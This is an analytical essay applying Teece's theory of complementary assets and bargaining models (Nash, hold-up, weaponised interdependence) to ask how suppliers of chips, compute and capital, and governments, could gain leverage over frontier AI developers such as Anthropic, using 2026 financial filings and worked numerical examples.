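# Which complementary assets give leverage over frontier AI developers?

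## What are complementary assets, and which ones does an AI developer need?

A complementary asset is something an innovator needs, besides the innovation itself, to turn it into a product that people will buy, such as a factory, a sales force or a network of repair shops. The economist David Teece popularized the idea in "Profiting from Technological Innovation", published in *Research Policy* in 1986, where he tried to explain why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions to others. By 1999 it was the most cited paper in the journal's history, according to Teece's own publication list, and economists have since applied its argument to artificial intelligence. A *frontier developer*, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, needs chips, buildings, electricity, money and buyers, and others own or control most of these.

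### The body scanner

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, begins with EMI, a British company that sold records, films and electronics. In the late 1960s, an EMI engineer, Godfrey Hounsfield, did the work that led to the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images of the body. Teece ranks it as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, and General Electric began taking orders for a competing machine in 1976. By 1978 another American firm, Technicare, had overtaken EMI in market share, and GE soon overtook Technicare. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, EMI's scanner business collapsed and EMI had to accept rescue by another British company, Thorn, which later sold what was left of the scanner business to GE.

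EMI's scanner was far more sophisticated than the usual hospital equipment, so buyers needed training, support and servicing. EMI could not provide these services or easily contract for them, and was slow to see how much they mattered. Teece thinks a partnership with a firm like Siemens would probably have supplied them. GE and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for servicing it well. They could also take EMI's machine apart and copy its essential features. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims and it kept receiving royalties, but most of the profits had gone to other firms.

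In 1977 the Carter administration, worried about health costs, began to require federal approval for purchases of expensive equipment such as scanners, and the market shrank sharply. The government's control over these purchases therefore contributed to the company's fall, as did the service networks of EMI's rivals. But GE and Technicare gained market share under the same rule.

### Protection from imitation, and three kinds of asset

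Economists use the term *appropriability regime* for how well law, secrecy and technical difficulty protect an innovation from imitation. The regime is strong for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup, which the company can keep secret while selling the drink. It is weak for the simplex algorithm, an optimisation method that anyone can use after reading about it. Teece considers weak protection normal, because rivals can invent around many patents at modest cost and a trade secret lasts only as long as rivals cannot work it out from the product.

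*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) draws the same distinction among companies that sell AI products to a single profession, such as law or accounting. A tool that summarises documents has weak protection because customers can get nearly the same result by giving a frontier model an ordinary prompt, while a tool that depends on training data no rival can obtain has strong protection. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that either intellectual property or secrecy will keep capable newcomers from developing competing frontier models for long.

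Teece then sorts complementary assets by who depends on whom.

- **Generic assets** serve many purposes. A factory for running shoes uses general equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles. For an AI developer the plainest example is cash.
- **Specialised assets** involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping needs trucks, but a trucker can cheaply swap the container for a flatbed and carry something else. An advanced chip factory stands in a similar position towards an AI developer, because the factory can also sell its capacity to makers of phones.
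- **Cospecialised assets** involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, and those shops needed Mazda's engine. Amazon and the developer Anthropic come close to this. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's chips and cloud services, so Anthropic must fit its software to those chips while Amazon builds for a buyer it could not quickly replace.

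How an asset is classified depends on who is buying it. Hydari and Muzaffar class *compute*, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, as generic, reasoning that anyone can rent it. That is fair for a legal software firm, but not for a frontier developer, which needs compute in quantities that very few sellers can deliver.

### Where the profits go

Teece's prediction follows from these two ideas. If an invention is easy to imitate, many firms can offer it, but none can sell it without the necessary specialised equipment, distribution or service. Those assets are then scarce, and the profits go to their owners. Teece allows that an owner with an airtight monopoly over such an asset could take all the profits if the invention is weakly protected. An inventor with strong protection has time to build or buy the missing assets, and one who needs only generic assets can hire them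 from any of several suppliers. Until an industry settles on a dominant design, firms compete mainly over the design itself, and complementary assets matter little.

IBM's personal computer of 1981 is the opposite of the scanner case. Its architecture was ordinary and most of its parts were off-the-shelf, but IBM had an established name and access to shops, and it published enough technical information for other companies to build products for the machine. By IBM's estimate, those companies offered at least 3,000 hardware and software products for it by mid-1983. IBM neither owned most of these complements nor signed contracts for them.

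All this concerns profit, whereas *leverage* is the ability to change what a developer does by granting, withholding or attaching conditions to something it needs. A licensing office that earns nothing from a developer may have considerable say in its conduct, even when an investor who makes a fortune from it has none. Teece does give one example that is about conduct. Some inventors of petrochemical processes license them together with a proprietary catalyst that the licensee cannot work out how to make. A licensee who breaks the contract can lose the catalyst and may have to close the plant.

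Even a well-protected innovator faces one serious threat, which is that someone else gains exclusive control of an asset it must have. Teece thought this could rarely happen without a government's cooperation. How much the government gains depends on what it controls. A country whose only unique asset is its own market can redirect only the profits from sales there, while one that hosts the world's cheapest manufacturing site can claim a share of much larger profits. Such a position is now called a *chokepoint*, a stage of supply with so few sources that whoever controls it can cut others off.

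The 1986 theory dealt with one product at a time. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, extends it to *enabling technologies*, which keep improving and make further inventions possible in the industries that adopt them, and names AI as one. The firms that pioneer these technologies typically keep a tiny fraction of the value they create. Pilkington, the British firm that introduced the float process for making glass in 1959, had strong patents on a method that by 1974 had cut production costs by about 75%. It still licensed the process to any firm that wanted it, for 6% of revenues, because it could not build plants around the world alone. The problem is worse for technologies with wider uses, because no single firm owns the complements for every industry, and licensees know that the inventor cannot credibly threaten to serve the whole market alone. Teece adds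 that the scarce asset can change over time and may be another technology. Progress in AI, for example, depended on cheaper and faster processors and memory. Frontier developers are better placed than Pilkington in one respect, since they sell their own applications directly to users.

### From chip design to paying user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace who supplies whom among about 9,700 organisations in AI. The result is a network more than a chain, because the same company can be another's supplier, investor and rival. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large model developers. Readers can trace one path through it by following Anthropic's Claude models.

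The route begins with the *accelerator*, a chip built for AI calculations. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale, Google designs its TPUs, and Amazon designs its Trainium chips. All four leave the manufacturing to other companies, mostly TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and fast memory from a few other firms. Forkast lists all four families of accelerator among Claude's sources of compute. This variety protects Anthropic against a quarrel with Amazon or a shortage at Nvidia, but a stoppage at TSMC would affect all four designs. Forkast therefore overstates the protection when it describes the variety as a way to ensure that no single geopolitical or supply-chain failure can halt the company.

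Finished accelerators go into data centres, many of which belong to *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The industry measures data-centre capacity by the electricity it draws. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic has agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five. It also rents capacity from SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which draws on SpaceX's own filing, the Colossus 1 site in Memphis has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, for which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. Five gigawatts is nearly seventeen times that capacity. Data centres therefore also need power generation, and developers will go far to find it. Forkast describes a six-year,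 $10 billion deal for 133 megawatts of hydropowered capacity in Norway.

Anthropic has to commit the money for all this long before the revenue arrives. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows $141 billion raised, $131 billion still on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. The commitments are about six times the cash, so customers and new investors must supply the rest. Some investors are also suppliers. Amazon holds Anthropic notes and non-voting shares, supplies the company with chips and data centres, and, as Fortune notes, sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock cloud service. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly strategic business partners.

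Once the developer has secured hardware and money, its research staff train the model on data, and the developer offers it to customers through its own applications and other companies' platforms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the compute contracts bind Anthropic for years, even though its customers can leave whenever they like.

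| What the developer needs | What it does | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment | Prints and etches circuits on silicon | ASML for the most advanced lithography; American and Japanese firms for other tools |
| Fabrication | Turns a design into working chips | Mostly TSMC; Samsung and Intel compete |
| Memory | Feeds data to the accelerator fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
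| Accelerators | Do the calculations for training and use | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |
| Data centres | House, connect and cool the accelerators | Amazon, Google, Microsoft; newer entrants such as SpaceX |
| Power | Runs the data centre | Utilities, grid operators, private generators |
| Capital | Pays for compute ahead of revenue | Venture funds, hyperscalers, public shareholders, lenders |
| Data | Gives the model its material and its corrections | Publishers, online platforms, users; suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor |
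| Staff | Design, train and test the model | The researchers themselves, who can resign |
| Distribution | Puts the model in front of users | Cloud marketplaces, app stores, the developer's own applications |
| Customers | Bring in revenue and show where the model fails | Businesses, consumers, governments |

Azoulay and colleagues give a different list of generative AI's complementary assets, which includes safety procedures and benchmarks. By that list, the people who test models would also be part of the chain.

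### Who might want leverage, and for what

Governments have the most reasons to want leverage over AI developers, and those reasons can conflict. A June 2026 order in the Federal Register (2026) commits the United States to promoting AI innovation and security with private companies, and to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. A government may want to keep the best chips from developers in a rival country, to get a model for its own armed forces on its own terms, or to stop the release of a model it considers dangerous.

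On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents, and for now it uses the existing legal definition of AI. When a federal agency writes "super intelligence", it therefore means AI in general, including systems that don't outperform people.

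Customers mostly want lower prices, reliable service and assurances about their data. Some also care about what the model will refuse to do. This may matter a great deal to a defence ministry, which is both a customer and part of a government.

A safety regime is any law, treaty or agreement among companies that sets conditions on how developers train and release powerful models. It might require outside testing before release, better security against theft, or a slower pace of training. A regime can enforce such requirements through a complementary asset only if the asset's owner cooperates or a government can compel the owner, and if the developer has no good substitute. A rule that denies accelerators to anyone who refuses testing will fail if the developer can rent the same chips abroad, or if the seller would rather drop the condition than lose the sale.

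## Have the owners of complementary assets taken the profits from AI?

In 2024 Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's theory to generative AI and forecast that a few established firms would dominate the supply of models because they controlled the complementary assets. Newcomers would build applications on top of those models, as app makers do on smartphones. We can test this forecast against the financial results of late 2026 and the stock-market listing of Anthropic, which had sold nothing before 2023.

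### Why the assets were supposed to matter more than the models

The argument starts with how knowledge about models spreads. Patents protect little of this knowledge. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017, and much AI research is probably too abstract to patent. Developers can still keep secret their training data, their models' trained parameters (the weights) and the practical skill of making a training run work, which textbooks do not teach. Azoulay and colleagues accept that this secrecy strongly protects the pioneers for a time, but they expect the protection to erode as engineers change employers.

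Azoulay and colleagues' main evidence of leakage is Llama, a language model that Meta offered to researchers in early 2023. About a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted the weights online. Modified versions appeared within a month, and 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced by the end of 2023 were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But Meta was already sharing the model with researchers, so the leak is weak evidence about weights that never leave a developer's servers. Azoulay and colleagues also acknowledge that the leak did not stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

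The second half of the argument is that anyone who obtains a leaked model still has to pay for compute, serve millions of users and find data that is not public. Some of the original developer's advantages grow with success, since users' corrections can improve a model and a better model attracts more users. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion, so it would control how its next model was trained even though it gave its models away. Azoulay and colleagues add that strict safety requirements could strengthen the leading firms further, because those firms have already paid for safety systems.

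They propose four remedies:

- A neutral public body would test models against credible benchmarks.
- Courts and agencies would settle questions such as the use of copyrighted training data sooner.
- Governments would help smaller firms and academics share infrastructure, for example by having research funders negotiate for compute in bulk and hand it out as credits.
- Competition authorities would watch how the owners of models treat the companies that build on them.

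For now they prefer these measures to compulsory licensing, which might discourage innovation. They also see some hope in a "rogue" giant such as Meta releasing its models for its own commercial reasons, though they doubt it would do so indefinitely.

The economist Joshua Gans agreed that models would leak but doubted that anyone could yet identify the decisive assets. In the 1990s he, like many others, had expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the last stretch of the network to each user. Regulators worked to open those networks, and by the time they had largely succeeded, the main winner was Google, which had not existed when the concern arose. Gans thinks Google won by solving the internet's biggest problem, finding things on it. He did not know what AI's equivalent problem was and thought the current players were unlikely to solve it. The example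 weakens the forecast less than it seems to, because regulation may be one reason the telephone companies could not charge Google for reaching its users. Azoulay and colleagues cite Gans when they concede that the decisive assets may not be visible yet, in which case new entrants could lead the oligopoly.

### Profits along the supply chain

The owners of scarce assets currently make far more profit than AI developers. Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or 67% of its $115.8 billion revenue. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, and about half of that was net profit (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 22% of Nvidia's operating profit, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to its amended filing (Nolan, 2026,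 *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

OpenAI seems further from profit. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. In March 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $2 billion a month and a valuation of $852 billion.

The biggest winner is Nvidia, whereas the forecast by Azoulay and colleagues was about the kind of company that buys from it, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which develop models and own the data centres to run them. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Much of that money is a bet on future demand for AI. Nvidia books its profit when it sells the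 chips, but its customers must wait years to learn whether the chips pay for themselves, so comparing profits during a building boom favours the suppliers.

### Is Anthropic a counterexample?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day's trading. Anthropic had sales of $41 million in 2023 and became one of the most valuable companies in the world by selling its own model.

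Defenders of the forecast could reply that Azoulay and colleagues already counted Anthropic among the leading firms in 2024. The paper's "incumbents" are sometimes the pioneers of generative AI and sometimes the older technology giants. If Azoulay and colleagues meant only that a few firms would supply the best models, they have been right so far. But their comparison with smartphones suggests they meant that the giants would confine newcomers to applications, and Anthropic is a clear counterexample to that.

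But Amazon and Google own a good deal of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon held 14.6% of its stock at the listing and Google 13.4%. Their shares, for which they had paid roughly $51 billion, were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. The $308 billion is only a fifth of the $1.5 trillion valuation, which evidently counts shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon also has notes that could become stock worth another $128 billion, so the two companies have a claim on between 20% and 30% of Anthropic's value, and most of the value belongs to others. Their gain is also partly a reward for investing cash early, since a pension fund that invested on the same dates and terms would have made the same percentage.

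Anthropic's payments to the giants show their position as owners of complementary assets more clearly. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion for compute by July 2033, on top of its decade-long commitment to Amazon, and it owes both sums whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud providers also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces. Peterson puts those fees at about 16% of marketplace sales in 2025, or nearly 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes all its suppliers a combined $69.8 billion for compute and infrastructure in the year to September 2027. A full year of revenue at the third quarter's pace would fall just short of that amount.

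The trend has nevertheless favoured Anthropic. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Some fall was likely anyway, because a developer pays to train a model before earning anything from it. But if suppliers could take all the value of Claude, they would have raised their prices as Anthropic's revenue grew. The owners of scarce assets have taken most of the profit so far and have a large claim on Anthropic's later earnings, but they did not keep Anthropic out of the market.

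### What the valuations take for granted

A share price reflects profits that investors expect, and those may never come. Peterson therefore works backwards, taking each company's valuation as given and calculating the revenue that would justify it. In its basic form the equation is

$$P=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{R_t\,m_t}{(1+r)^t}+\frac{R_{10}\,m_{10}\,(1+g)}{(r-g)(1+r)^{10}}$$

*P* is the valuation, *R* is revenue in year *t*, and *m* is the share of revenue left as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate *r* reduces the value of money that arrives later. The sum covers the first ten years, and the last term covers all later years, when cash flow grows at a steady rate *g*, which Peterson sets at 2%.

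Peterson starts from the companies' valuations and annual revenue in the spring of 2026: $852 billion and $24 billion for OpenAI, and $965 billion and $47 billion for Anthropic. Peterson assumes that both begin by losing ten cents on each dollar of revenue and that the margin then improves in a straight line. The table shows the annual revenue each would need in year ten.

| Discount rate | Cash margin in year ten | OpenAI | Anthropic |
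|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together would need $2.79 trillion a year in revenue under the first set of assumptions and $733 billion under the last. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash received after year ten, so the valuations depend on the companies still having a strong position in the late 2030s and beyond. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, a figure Peterson picks for illustration, the two companies would need between 15% and 56% of it.

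Anthropic's valuation has since risen to $1.75 trillion. By the same equation, the company would need about $2.7 trillion in annual sales to justify that valuation on the harsher assumptions and $0.7 trillion on the milder ones. Even the lower figure is about ten times Anthropic's current sales and one and a half times Nvidia's.

Peterson thinks sales of access to models could be enough, but finds the conditions demanding and considers other sources of income. Both companies could license technology, take royalties on drugs or own businesses that use their models. Complementary assets in their customers' industries would then matter too. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The work cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo sells a product based on it, and neither company has disclosed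 whether OpenAI receives a share.

### Has it become harder to copy a frontier model?

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's rise is that Azoulay and colleagues underestimated how well developers can protect what they know. Amazon's behaviour supports this. It has chips, data centres, cloud customers and its own Nova models, yet it put about $18 billion into Anthropic and resells Claude. It would have had little reason to do so if the knowledge needed to build a frontier model circulated freely. GE did not need to buy a stake in EMI, because it could learn how the scanner worked by taking it apart. The evidence from Google is less clear. Google has similar assets to Amazon and built a strong rival in Gemini, but its own researchers invented the transformer, so its success may owe as much to knowledge as to data centres.

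Speed probably helps as much as secrecy. By the time a rival has matched one model, the developer is selling a better one, and customers who want the best will pay for it. But competition pushes prices down. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3% to 4% of its third-quarter revenue. Cheaper models can also satisfy many users. Peterson notes that the volume of text OpenAI's models processed on Vercel, a cloud platform that sells access to many companies' models, nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of that text at published prices rose by only about 15%.

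Scale is harder to assign to one side. A developer that stays ahead by using more compute than its rivals is hard to imitate, but its protection depends on an asset that other companies mostly own. Anthropic ran short of long-term capacity in the third quarter and had to buy compute on short contracts at much higher prices. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. The company now plans its own dedicated infrastructure, which fits Teece's advice to innovators whose lead gives them time to build the assets they lack.

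The two explanations imply different outcomes when chips and data centres become plentiful. If secrecy and speed protect Anthropic, its margins should widen as compute gets cheaper. If the cost of compute has been keeping rivals away, more of them should catch up as it falls, and Anthropic's margins should shrink along with its suppliers'. Compute was still too scarce in late 2026 to test either prediction properly.

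### Shares without votes

These explanations concern who gets the profits, which Anthropic's share structure separates almost completely from control of the company. According to Anthropic's filing, the non-voting stock that Amazon and Google hold carries the same claim on profits as ordinary shares. A company organised by the co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, although Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Amazon therefore cannot use its shares, however valuable they become, to make Anthropic delay a model, accept outside testing or drop a customer. Any power it has over such decisions must come from the chips, data centres and customers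 that Anthropic would lose in a dispute.

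## When does owning something a developer needs become leverage?

How much a developer would lose in a dispute with a supplier depends on its *fallback*, meaning what a party would get if it walked away from a deal. Economists also call this an outside option. A developer with a good fallback can refuse most demands, even from the maker of the world's best chips.

### Bargaining with a fallback

The mathematician John Nash found a way to put numbers on this. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain from a deal but had to agree on its terms. He measured their gains from the outcome without any deal and laid down three conditions for a solution:

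- The two do not settle for a deal if another would make both better off.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Taking away options that they would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal.

The only deal that satisfies all three is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the two sides can pay each other money, each gains the same amount.

An invented example, in billions of dollars a year, shows how this works for a developer. It earns *V* = 100 with one supplier's chips, before paying for them. With the next-best chips it would have *F* = 80 left after paying. The supplier could sell its chips to someone else for 15. At a price *p*, the developer gains 100 − *p* − 80 over its fallback and the supplier gains *p* − 15, so the two always share a surplus of 5. Nash's solution is the price that maximises

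$$(100-p-80)(p-15)$$

which is 17.5. Each side then gains 2.5.

Now suppose the supplier keeps this price but adds a condition, such as outside testing before each release. Testing costs the developer money and time, and it will agree only if the cost is no more than

$$V-p-F=100-17.5-80=2.5$$

The developer's whole business runs on these chips, yet their supplier can impose only a small condition. If the supplier cut its price to 15, it could ask for a condition costing the developer up to 5. If it charged 20, it would take the whole surplus as money and could not impose any condition. High profits like Nvidia's are therefore weak evidence of leverage over conduct, because a supplier may have already used all its bargaining power to get a high price.

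Nash assumed that the two sides bargain equally well and know exactly what the other wants. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a reason to expect an equal split. The side with the bigger share loses more if talks fail, so it has less incentive to be tough. His model can also produce an unequal split if one side is the stronger bargainer. The assumption that each side knows what the other wants is harder to defend. A developer has good reason to exaggerate how good its fallback is, and a supplier that guesses wrong may ask for too much and lose the sale.

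The sociologist Richard Emerson described power in similar terms, but without prices, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which is greater the more B wants what A controls and smaller the easier it is for B to get it elsewhere. Emerson measures power by the resistance that A could overcome, which is the 2.5 in the example. His account also allows for motives other than money. The founders who control Anthropic's votes might refuse a condition that costs little because they object to it on principle, or accept a costly one because they agree with it.

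Emerson adds that two parties can depend on each other equally and still have power over each other. Close partners can each have a great deal of influence over the other, while casual acquaintances have almost none. Amazon and Anthropic are more like close partners.

### After the developer has committed

A developer's bargaining position weakens once it has built its business around one supplier. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains that some investments lose value in any other use, and that making one can turn competition among many bidders into a relationship with very few. UBS quotes an example from the economist Oliver Hart in which a coal mine can deal with any of the country's power companies until one builds a plant next door. After that, the mine and the plant depend mostly on each other.

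*Hold-up* means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment that is hard to move. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. Its owner leases it to a newspaper publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the machine. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer little more than $3,500. The owner is better off accepting, and so risks losing about $2,000 a day.

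The owner can do the same to the publisher. If no other press is quickly available, the owner can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by alleging a breakdown or high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues use this risk to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not. A book publisher can plan ahead and use a press anywhere in the country, but a newspaper has to print immediately. A developer running a model for paying customers is in much the same position as the newspaper.

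Suppose the developer in the example would need a year to move to the next-best chips and would earn only 20 in the meantime. If a contract fixes the price at 17.5, the developer would accept a condition costing it up to 100 − 17.5 − 20 = 62.5, which is 25 times the earlier figure. Without the contract, the supplier could also raise its price. An equal split of the surplus of 65 would put the price at 47.5, and the developer would then accept a further condition costing up to 32.5. A contract that protects the developer only from price rises therefore lets the supplier demand costlier changes to the developer's conduct.

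This extra leverage lasts for one year. The developer could agree to a condition, prepare its move while complying, and leave when the new chips are ready. A year is still long enough to delay a release or to obtain information the developer cannot take back.

### The right to exclude

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat owning an asset as having only the right to exclude others from it. Their example is a chef on a luxury yacht who can spend 100 learning a cuisine that one rich customer values at 240. The skill is useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives him 80, less than the skill costs him, so he doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't have to share with the skipper, who is easy to replace. He then gets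 half, or 120, so he learns the cuisine.

The chef plans around whoever will be able to keep him off the boat, even though nobody orders him to. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects to need Amazon's data centres for a decade has an incentive to make choices that suit Amazon, whether or not Amazon asks for them.

But the right to exclude is blunt when the user is an independent company. Hart and Moore note that an employer can fire one worker, while a customer of another firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A cloud company that objects to a developer's new model cannot dismiss the executive who approved it. It can only cut the developer off, and its contract may not allow that. According to *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, owners may use an asset in any way consistent with prior contracts, custom and law. A developer can therefore negotiate protective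 terms before it signs, and a legislature can restrict the owner later.

### Governments and network hubs

A supplier acting alone cannot stop a developer from switching to a competitor's product, but a government with authority over both companies can. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power *weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because newcomers prefer to connect where most others already have. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Banks founded it to make payments efficient, but it also gave governments a place to intervene.

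A state with authority over a hub can use it as a chokepoint, cutting others off. It can also watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2021) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. In Nash's terms, a state that can cut others off can make their fallback worse.

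To use a hub as leverage, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. The United States could collect information from the internet companies on its territory, but it had no institutions for making them shut other countries out. In finance it did have such institutions, but SWIFT is based near Brussels, so the United States needed its allies to agree. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers for a single point of control.

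In the invented example, suppose one government binds every supplier and *F* falls to 0. If the price stays at 17.5, the developer will accept any condition that costs less than 82.5, which is everything it earns after paying for chips. American export controls on chips are an attempt to lower *F* for Chinese developers.

| Situation | Developer's fallback | Price | Costliest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
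| Next-best chips are available at once | 80 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Switching takes a year and a contract fixes the price | 20 | 17.5 | 62.5, for that year |
| Switching takes a year and the supplier can raise the price | 20 | 47.5 | 32.5, for that year |
| One government binds every supplier | 0 | 17.5 | 82.5 |

Suppliers could try to do the same by agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. A developer facing a condition that costs it 40 would pay a defecting supplier up to 40 above the usual price to escape it. A voluntary boycott is therefore more likely to break down when its demands cost the developer more. Governments face a similar temptation when the suppliers are in several countries, because each country could win business for its own firms by staying out of the boycott.

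### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Cutting the developer off would cost the supplier 2.5 a year, because it charges the developer 17.5 and could get only 15 elsewhere. If the next-best chips were available immediately, the developer would also lose 2.5, and neither side could easily pressure the other. If switching took a year, the developer would lose 62.5 over that year by refusing the supplier's terms. The supplier may also lose more than 2.5. For example, if it had built a data centre for this developer and needed a year to find another tenant, it would lose the full 17.5.

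Klein and colleagues say that a press owner's threat to remove the press is credible even if it is illegal, because a short stoppage would cost the publisher so much. The publisher's potential loss explains why it would fear the threat, but not why the owner would carry it out. Organizations and Markets' *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009) mentions two further deterrents: a damaged reputation in the market and retaliation by current trading partners. A supplier that cuts off one developer over a point of conduct may also give its other customers a reason to look for alternatives.

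A developer should therefore believe the threat if obedience is worth more to the supplier than the expected cost. This is unlikely when the supplier cares only about money and the condition brings it none. A government can make stopping the cheaper choice by fining the supplier more than 2.5 for continuing to sell or paying it more than 2.5 to stop. The government then has to be willing to accept the political consequences of enforcing its rule.

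The developer must also believe that complying will end the demands. If it expects a second demand as soon as it meets the first, it has little reason to give in. Williamson distinguishes credible threats, which deter rivals, from credible commitments, which make people willing to trade. He lists several ways to make commitments credible, including disclosure, audits and procedures for settling disputes.

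Audits also let a supplier or government check whether the developer has done what it agreed to. If nobody can check, the developer's best course is to accept the condition and ignore it. Some conditions are much easier to check than others. An inspector can count the chips in a building more easily than judge whether a developer tested a model as thoroughly as it promised.

### Six tests

These ideas lead to six questions about any asset that a developer needs.

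1. Is the asset essential? If the developer could earn nearly as much with none of it, nobody gains much power by withholding it.
2. Are there few sources? The supplier in the example could ask for only 2.5 because a rival's chips were almost as good.
3. Is replacement slow? A delay of one year raised the limit to 62.5, even though the same rival still existed.
4. Can the holders act together? When there are several, they need a government or a binding agreement to stop one of them from selling to the developer anyway.
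5. Can they afford to carry out the threat? The cost includes lost sales, legal penalties and the reactions of other customers or countries.
6. Can they see whether the developer complies? Without this, they can punish a developer but cannot reliably change what it does.

The fourth question does not apply to a sole supplier, because it has no other suppliers to coordinate with. But it still has no useful leverage if it cannot afford to stop selling or cannot tell whether a developer is keeping its word.

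### Does using a lever destroy it?

An obvious objection to influencing developers this way is that using leverage once teaches the target to depend less on whoever holds it. Emerson predicted this, because he thought unequal relationships were unstable. He identified four changes that would balance them. The weaker party can want the thing less, find other sources, join forces with others in its position, or give the stronger party a reason to value the relationship more. Farrell and Newman saw signs of this among states. After the United States moved to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans, by imposing sanctions, were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

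The objection is right about the direction of change, but it overstates how much of the damage comes from using the leverage. Klein and colleagues expected a publisher to seek standby presses merely because hold-up was possible. According to a passage quoted by Organizations and Markets, their main purpose was to explain the arrangements firms make to avoid hold-up. Anthropic already uses four families of accelerator. Developers will therefore diversify even if a government never uses its power over chips, though probably more slowly.

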